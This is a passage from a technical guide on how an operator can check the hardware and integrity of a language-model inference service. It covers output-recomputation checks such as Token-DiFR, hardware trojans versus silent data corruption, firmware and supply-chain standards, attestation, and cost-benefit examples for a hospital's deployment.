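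The method made no errors in these tests, which covered A100 and RTX 4090 GPUs. But the team chose the limits after examining some of the same results, so the method might be less accurate on other set-ups. They also warn that 8-bit floating-point inference is hard to distinguish from 16-bit, and that small changes to a prompt or model are harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, checks the tokens in the reply instead. Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, but a verifier who knows the seed, the number that starts the random generator, can repeat those choices. The verifier adds the same random noise to its own logits and calculates

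difference = score of the verifier's token − score of the service's token

If the verifier and the service choose the same token, the difference is zero. Suppose the verifier gives "Paris" a score of 12.0, "Lyon" 11.9 and "banana" 3.0. If the service chose "Lyon", the difference is 0.1, which rounding could explain, but rounding could hardly explain the difference of 9 if it chose "banana".

More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest systems. Token-DiFR could detect almost perfectly whether a service was using a 4-bit version of a model instead of the 16-bit one by averaging the differences over 300 tokens. It needed roughly 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect an 8-bit KV cache.

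A test that tolerates larger differences in output misses more tampering. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, normal differences between A100 and H200 GPUs were large enough to hide a small change in the randomness setting from the basic version of the test. One legitimate inference engine differed about as much as the 8-bit KV cache did, so the team left that engine out of the main comparison. Someone has to decide which differences to accept, and a comparison between vendors would probably need a wider tolerance.

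### What carries over to hardware trojans

Ong, Karvonen and their colleagues designed these methods to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, change its settings or run faulty software. The same procedure can be used to test for tampered hardware. The tester records the input and seed, recomputes the answer on a trusted system, and looks for differences too large to come from rounding. The reported detection rates are for problems that affect most answers, so they do not apply to tampered hardware, where a trojan may affect only one answer in millions.

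Averaging also makes a rarely triggered trojan harder to detect. One wrong token with a difference of 9 adds only 0.0009 to an average over 10,000 tokens, and Token-DiFR also caps extreme differences. A verifier looking for a trojan should instead examine the largest individual differences. The closest test by Karvonen and colleagues used a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens. Giving more weight to rare, large differences helped detect it, but a bug that common is still far easier to find than a rare trigger.

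Detection also depends on where a method checks the computation. HAMLOCK changes the logits, but TOPLOC checks the activations before them, so it would miss the change even on an input that triggered the trojan. Token-DiFR would probably flag the resulting token.

Both teams used NVIDIA GPUs on both sides of the comparison, so neither showed how well these methods work between vendors. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) comes closer to a cross-vendor check, with software that reproduces an NVIDIA GPU's rounding exactly on an ordinary CPU. For parts of a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, the emulated results matched those of real GPUs in every bit, including all 71 million numbers compared in one attention block. The CPU can come from a different company, and the comparison doesn't have to allow for rounding differences. *Hawkeye* (2026) is also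 meant to let an auditor repeat a GPU's work on a CPU.

Exact comparison requires the service to record the GPU type, weights, software versions, batch size and how it split the model across GPUs. Some kernels for 4-bit and 8-bit models add numbers in an unpredictable order and can't be reproduced this way. The emulator uses tables of results copied from real GPUs, so it would copy the effects of any tampering that was active when Cankaya recorded them. A trojan waiting for a rare trigger probably would not have been active then, so the tables would not include its effects.

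Cankaya also found that different cards of the same GPU model gave identical results under the same conditions. Comparing the results of two such cards could therefore expose a trojan present in only one of them, without an emulator.

### Why sampled checks miss a rare trigger

Recomputing every answer would be expensive, so verifiers usually check a random sample. If a share p of answers is wrong and the verifier checks s of them, the chance of checking at least one wrong answer is

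P = 1 − (1 − p)ˢ

Cankaya gives the example of a service that misreports 0.1% of its computations. Checking 3,200 of them gives a 96% chance of catching it. If a trojan changes one answer in ten million, 3,200 checks have only about a 0.03% chance of catching it. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits randomly chosen requests and also relies on evidence from many of them, so it is better suited to detecting a provider that cheats often than a trojan that activates once.

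If an attacker sends a single triggering request and the operator recomputes a random 1% of traffic, the chance of catching it is 1%. But sampling real traffic has an advantage over laboratory tests, because an attacker who uses a special input has to send it to the service. An operator who has stored the inputs, seeds and settings can also recompute a suspicious answer later. This doesn't require knowing the trigger, since a chip without the trojan will give the correct answer.

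### Telling an attack from a fault

A confirmed wrong answer is much more likely to be an accident than an attack. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without reporting an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report of six interruptions from this cause in 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100 GPUs, or roughly one per 400 GPU-years. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts these events at 1.4% of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions. Google estimated that such an event occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. These figures exclude undetected errors.

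Ma and colleagues compared 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests with healthy ones running the same computation. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the numbers in one type of calculation were wrong. Three of the 15 showed no errors in that experiment. On others, errors came in bursts separated by long periods of correct results. Some machines had been healthy at first and began to fail only after use.

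*SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs, reports that standard synthetic tests miss over 60% of such devices. The errors often depend on the data being processed, and many appear only as the chip ages. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that heavy training workloads can activate defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would probably miss. A GPU that passes its tests and later gives wrong answers for certain data behaves much like one with a hardware trojan.

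Small errors are also hard to distinguish from rounding. Altenbernd (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, notes that corruption can resemble harmless numerical noise but can also disrupt training. Repeating the latest training step after a suspicious update limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Lei, Zheng and colleagues, in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, say that existing methods for detecting corruption in large training runs either use too many resources or miss too many errors.

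Repeating a suspicious request on several chips can narrow down the cause.

| Where the operator repeats the request | Defect in one chip | Trojan in one chip | Trojan in the shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same chip | The error may or may not return | The error returns if the input is the trigger | The error returns if the input is the trigger |
| Another chip of the same model | Correct answer | Correct answer | Same error, if the input is the trigger |
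| An independent vendor's chip | Correct answer | Correct answer | Correct answer |

An error that appears on every chip of the same model suggests a flaw in the chip's design, but it can also come from software the chips share. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug in Anthropic's inference service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes made the language model insert Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The operator also has to repeat the test with different software before attributing the error to the chip.

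If only one chip gives the error, a defect is the more likely explanation. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a software vendor's summary of Meta's work, gives a rate of about one silent fault per thousand devices. Nobody knows how many chips have trojans, but if one in a million did, and both problems were equally likely to produce the error, a defect would be a thousand times more likely. Repeating the request can't distinguish a trojan in a single chip from a defect that depends on the data. Telling them apart would require opening the chip and comparing it with a trusted layout.

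## How should an operator assess the hardware behind an inference service?

An operator should start with quick, inexpensive checks against attacks that researchers have shown to work. On a single server, an administrator can list the GPUs, remove unnecessary accounts and turn on memory protections within a few days. Attestation and recomputation take longer to set up, and few operators have a good reason to pay someone to open a chip.

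The steps below are in rough order of value for effort, best first, except that the replacement plan comes last because it depends on what the other steps can detect. The effort column gives rough estimates for one server.

| Step | Effort | Evidence it yields |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Estimate what a wrong or leaked answer would cost | An afternoon | A limit on how much checking is worth paying for |
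| 2. List devices, memory types, firmware versions and users | A day | An inventory to compare with security notices |
| 3. Remove untrusted users | A day | A short list of accounts that can run code on the GPU |
| 4. Turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and watch the error log | A day, then minutes a week | Settings read back after a restart, and error counts |
| 5. Update and verify firmware | A day or two per update | Versions that match the vendor's list |
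| 6. Check provenance and custody | Days, mostly waiting for suppliers | Invoices, parts lists and signed manifests |
| 7. Require attestation where the hardware supports it | Days to weeks | A signed report each time the machine starts |
| 8. Recompute a sample of answers elsewhere | Weeks, plus a second system | The share of real answers that agree |
| 9. Plan for replacing suspect devices | A day, plus the price of a spare | A tested spare and a record of what failed |

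### The cost of a bad answer

An operator should estimate the risks of wrong answers, leaks and outages separately, because different steps protect against each. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to draft discharge summaries. A wrong dose could injure a patient, and a leaked prompt would reveal a medical record. In an outage, doctors would just write the summaries themselves for a day. This hospital should worry more about corrupted weights and spying than about someone crashing a card.

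The operator should also write down who would notice a wrong answer. A doctor who checks every draft against the patient's chart can catch errors from any cause, whether a hardware trojan or an ordinary model mistake, but this check does not prevent leaks.

### Devices, users and memory settings

The inventory needs the exact model of each card, because Rowhammer has worked on some cards but not on others of the same generation and memory type. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* is a useful starting point, with a row for each layer of a confidential computing server and columns for the configuration and for the evidence or the person responsible. In its example, a Dell server with eight GPUs, the evidence for the server platform is a validation report from the manufacturer or integrator. When an operator fills in the template, several entries in the evidence column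 will rest on suppliers' claims.

An attacker could use any ordinary account on the machine, not only one belonging to another customer. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker with such an account and a fully updated operating system, so installing updates doesn't remove the need to limit accounts. Separate containers for each user aren't enough either, because Lin and colleagues include containers that share a GPU among GPUBreach's targets. The operator should move experiments to another machine, delete old accounts and run the model under an account that can't install packages.

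A customer who rents a card should check whether ECC is on, because Lin and colleagues found two unnamed cloud providers renting out A6000 and A4000 cards with it off by default. An empty error log on such a card isn't evidence that the card is free of errors, since it isn't checking for them. Having both ECC and the IOMMU on makes the known attacks much harder, though one version of GPUThor still got past both.

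### Firmware guidance and where it stops

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), also known as SP 800-193, is NIST's main advice on firmware. It recommends that a computer protect its firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that happen and recover quickly. According to *Turn Your Platform into a Fortress of Resilience*, a summary by the firmware vendor AMI, the guidelines cover GPUs, network controllers and storage devices as well as the computer's main start-up firmware.

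AMI also describes three grades. A "protected" computer resists changes but may not be able to repair its firmware. A "recoverable" one can detect and repair corruption, and a "resilient" one meets all the requirements. The guidelines are mainly for manufacturers, but a buyer can ask which grade a server meets and whether that includes the GPUs. No grade covers the chip's circuits, and firmware signed by a dishonest vendor would count as authorised.

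Updating firmware has risks of its own. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the combinations of GPU, firmware and driver that support confidential computing. According to its notes, version 1.6.0 of the firmware for some H100-generation servers could make a GPU disappear from the system during start-up in one protected mode, and an operator who runs version 1.8.0 or later in a confidential mode cannot go back to 1.7.1 or earlier. Blocking old versions keeps an attacker from reinstalling one with a known flaw, but it can also leave the operator stuck with a bad update, so it is sensible to test each update on one server first.

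An outside review gives better evidence than a version number. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops open designs for data-centre hardware, has run a firmware review programme called S.A.F.E. since 2023. The programme is meant for devices that include GPUs (Open Compute Project, *OCP S.A.F.E. Program*). *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process from the perspective of NCC Group, a company that carries out the reviews. The vendor hands over internal design documents and circuit diagrams. The narrowest review looks for flaws in a single component, often by reading the firmware's source code. A broader one also examines how components interact, and the broadest adds physical attacks. In one recent review, the team quickly showed that deliberately causing faults in a device's main chip could plausibly bypass its start-up checks.

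A S.A.F.E. review doesn't give a pass or fail result, so a buyer has to read the report for open problems. Each endorsement applies to one product with one firmware version. Kondziela and colleagues explain that results are published only if the vendor asks, although Microsoft describes the programme as making short results accessible to the whole community. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the device or that the vendor kept the results private, and a buyer can ask which is the case.

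The most specific 2026 guidance for accelerators is the project's S.O.L.I.D. requirements, released in January. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* lists several of them:

- Vendors must sign production firmware with a method that should resist quantum computers.
- The device must refuse to return to older firmware.
- A root of trust must measure the firmware and make the results available for attestation.
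- The root of trust must resist side-channel attacks and deliberately caused faults.
- System memory must support encryption.

The article promotes Keysight, which sells S.A.F.E. reviews, so its prediction that these requirements will become the default for business buyers deserves some caution. The requirements are also guidance for designing new products, and many existing cards could not meet them. Memory encryption would make the result of a Rowhammer attack harder for the attacker to choose, but it would not stop the attack, because a flipped bit in encrypted data still decrypts to a wrong value.

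The S.O.L.I.D. requirements list Caliptra, a design that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, as the preferred root of trust. Earlier designs put the root of trust outside the main chip (SiliconANGLE, 2022). Caliptra is part of the chip, so there is no external connection between the two for an attacker to tamper with. However, a foundry able to alter the accelerator could also alter Caliptra in the same production run.

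### Provenance and custody

A hardware bill of materials lists a product's parts, who made them and where. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a voluntary format for such lists in 2023, *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management*. If a vendor bought part of a product ready-made, the list can also include the components inside that part. For an H100 board, it could name the memory manufacturer and identify the Microchip controller that some boards have. If someone later found a flaw in that controller, the operator could search for affected boards instead of asking every supplier.

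The list describes the product at the time of sale, so a repair can make it out of date. CISA acknowledges that companies can't yet exchange these lists smoothly. The format records who supplied each component's firmware, but CISA did not cover where the firmware came from or how to examine it. The vendor also fills in the list itself, so it is unlikely to include an implant it doesn't know about.

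A signed manifest lets the buyer check some of this. *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (Diamond, Grayson and colleagues, 2022, SP 1800-34) describes a NIST project with Dell, HP, Intel and other manufacturers. The factory records a computer's parts, signs the record and ties it to a security chip or controller inside the machine. When the computer arrives, the buyer scans its parts and compares them with the record. The team recommends keeping a new machine on an isolated network until it passes.

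In one test, Diamond and colleagues gave Intel's tool the manifest for a different computer, and the check failed, as it should. In another, they changed the hardware of a virtual machine, and the monitoring software detected the change. These are easy cases, and they state they did not simulate a determined attacker. Legitimate repairs also cause mismatches, so the owner has to add a signed record of each change.

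The project covered laptops and servers, and some of its tools were prototypes. Intel's tool reads parts including the processor, memory, drives and power supplies, but the published list doesn't include GPUs. An operator should ask the manufacturer whether the server's manifest includes them. Much of the comparison relies on serial numbers that the parts themselves report, and a good counterfeit could copy those numbers. Seagate's drives gave stronger evidence in the same project, because each signed a fresh challenge with its own key.

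For cards without such a key, the operator has to rely on custody records, such as an invoice from an authorised distributor, serial numbers checked on arrival, and a log of who has opened the server. Second-hand and refurbished cards deserve more suspicion because repair is one of the most likely times for someone to replace firmware.

### Attestation and recomputation in practice

In the Open Compute Project's attestation design, a server first identifies which devices are present. It then checks each device's signed report and either accepts the device or decides how to respond to the failure. Operators could easily neglect the first and last steps. The GPU's report doesn't cover the server's other devices, and if a failed check is only logged, the machine will still receive the weights. After a failed check, the key server should withhold the decryption key until someone has investigated.

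Recomputing answers on a second system is much better at finding frequent errors than rare triggers. The operator must save a sample of real requests, which may contain private data, so the second system needs as much protection as the first. A customer of someone else's service can usually recompute answers only if the model is public and the provider discloses its settings.

### When a device looks suspicious

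The operator should decide in advance when to take a card out of service. Reasonable grounds are an uncorrectable memory error that returns after a restart, a firmware version that nobody installed, or a wrong answer that a second system doesn't reproduce. An administrator should copy the error logs, the version numbers and the inputs that caused the problem before anyone reinstalls firmware or returns the card under warranty, because reinstalling the firmware could destroy the only evidence of tampering.

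A spare card of a different type is less likely to share the same weakness, but the operator has to test the model on it beforehand. If the attacker may have taken over the host, the operator has to rebuild the machine and change its keys as well as replacing the card.

### A hospital's own server

Suppose the hospital runs an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on four RTX A6000 cards that it bought. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up 140 of the cards' 192 gigabytes of memory. Turning on ECC reduces the total to 180 gigabytes, which leaves 40 instead of 52 for the KV cache and other data. The hospital can accept that loss and the slowdown of up to 10% that ECC could cause.

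The inventory shows that several data scientists also use the server for experiments, so the hospital moves the experiments to another machine. This is probably the most useful change, because the known attacks on these cards need a program running on the GPU.

The model writes 2,000 drafts a day, and the hospital recomputes 1% of them, or 20. If a fault spoils 1% of drafts, the hospital has about a 76% chance of sampling at least one bad draft within a week. The hospital could then write the following trust statement.

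| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The weights on disk are the ones the developer published | Matching hashes | Verified |
| Only the inference service and two administrators can run programs on the server | Account list | Verified |
| ECC and the IOMMU are on | Settings read after a restart | Verified |
| Sampled drafts agree with a second system | Comparison records | Verified for those drafts |
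| The cards are new, and nobody tampered with them on the way | Distributor's invoice and delivery records | Supplier's word |
| The cards run genuine firmware | Version numbers that the cards report | Supplier's word |
| The developer trained the model on clean data | Developer's documentation | Supplier's word |
| No silent memory error has changed the weights since loading | None, because such errors leave no log entry | Unknown |
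| The circuits match NVIDIA's design | None | Unknown |

The hospital could reduce the uncertainty about silent errors by reloading the weights every night, which takes a few minutes, but it can do almost nothing about the circuits at a reasonable price.

### The same model on a rented confidential machine

A year later, the hospital rents a confidential virtual machine with one H100 GPU. The 16-bit model doesn't fit in the card's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the hospital quantises it to 8 bits, which reduces it to about 70 gigabytes. The new file has a different hash, and some backdoors appear only after quantisation, so the earlier tests no longer apply. The hospital has to test the 8-bit version before using it.

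| Claim | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| The 8-bit weights come from the published model | The hospital's own conversion, and a hash check inside the virtual machine | Verified |
| The virtual machine started with the hospital's software | CPU's signed quote | Verified, unless someone has stolen a CPU signing key |
| A genuine H100 started in confidential mode with firmware on NVIDIA's list | GPU's signed report | Verified |
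| That H100 is the one processing the prompts | CPU's quote, which a stolen key could forge | Supplier's word |
| Nobody has attached equipment to the server's memory | Provider's description of its building security | Supplier's word |
| Nobody tampered with the server before installation | Provider's purchasing policy | Supplier's word |
| No Rowhammer attack works on this card's memory | No reported success on a GPU with HBM | Unknown |
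| The circuits match NVIDIA's design | None | Unknown |

The hospital now has signed evidence about the GPU's firmware, but it no longer controls who can open the server, and two of the claims it verified depend on the provider's physical security. The provider could strengthen the statement by proving that the machine is in a guarded data centre, but it is unlikely to give one hospital the purchase history of a particular card.

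The clearest hardware improvement is probably the memory, because the hospital has moved from a card with a demonstrated Rowhammer problem to one without. Attestation mostly makes up for the trust the hospital lost by putting patients' records on someone else's computer. If the hospital's own server room is secure and few people can log in, moving for attestation alone would be hard to justify.

### How much checking is enough?

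Most operators should fix access control, packages and model provenance before spending much on hardware. Exposed keys and malicious packages have caused real breaches, including both LiteLLM compromises. Fixing these problems also reduces the hardware risk, because a Rowhammer attacker first needs to get a program onto the machine. Operators should revoke unused keys, lock package versions, wait a few days before installing new releases, and load weights only from safetensors files with known hashes.

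A rough calculation shows how large the difference can be. Let p be the yearly chance of an attack, r the share of that risk a measure removes, and L the loss if the attack succeeds. Then

yearly benefit = p × r × L

Suppose a company would lose $5 million in a serious breach. If it has a 2% chance each year of installing a malicious package, a measure that halves that risk is worth $50,000 a year. If its yearly chance of being harmed by a hardware trojan is one in 100,000, halving that risk is worth $25 a year. These probabilities are invented, and nobody has a reliable figure for trojans, but the trojan risk would have to be more than 2,000 times higher for halving it to be worth more than halving the package risk.

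Suppose that inspecting a sample of chips costs $500,000 and halves the risk of a hardware attack. If the yearly chance of an attack is one in 100,000, the inspection pays for itself within a year only if the possible loss is at least $100 billion. For a weapon that a foreign state wants to disable, the yearly chance might be 1%, and a possible loss of $100 million would be enough.

| Use | Where to start | Hardware measures that may be worth the cost |
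|---|---|---|
| Office drafting or a shop's chatbot | Accounts, packages and model files | ECC and the IOMMU |
| Hospital or bank | The same, plus human review of important answers | Attestation on rented machines and sampled recomputation |
| Vehicles | Signed updates and protection against tampering with the finished car | Parts lists, inspection of sample chips and a second system for safety decisions |
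| High-value private weights | Staff access and control of decryption keys | Whole machines in a guarded building, with custody records and attestation |
| Defence | All of the above | Diverse suppliers, inspection of sample chips and control over manufacturing |

Inspecting the chips in vehicles makes sense partly because of scale. If a carmaker puts the same chip in a million cars, the $500,000 inspection costs 50 cents per car. The chips will also stay in use for many years.

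Using chips from different suppliers helps when the main danger is a wrong answer. If two chips each have a 1% chance of containing a trojan that a given input would trigger, and the chances are independent, the chance that both fail on that input is 0.01%. If one foundry made both chips, the chances are not independent and the benefit is smaller. The system also needs a safe response when the chips disagree, such as slowing down if it controls a car.

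Using both suppliers makes the weights harder to keep secret. If each chip has a 1% chance of leaking them, running the model on both raises the chance of a leak to almost 2%. A company that mainly wants to protect private weights should therefore use fewer kinds of hardware and guard them closely, while a carmaker has good reason to pay for a second supplier.
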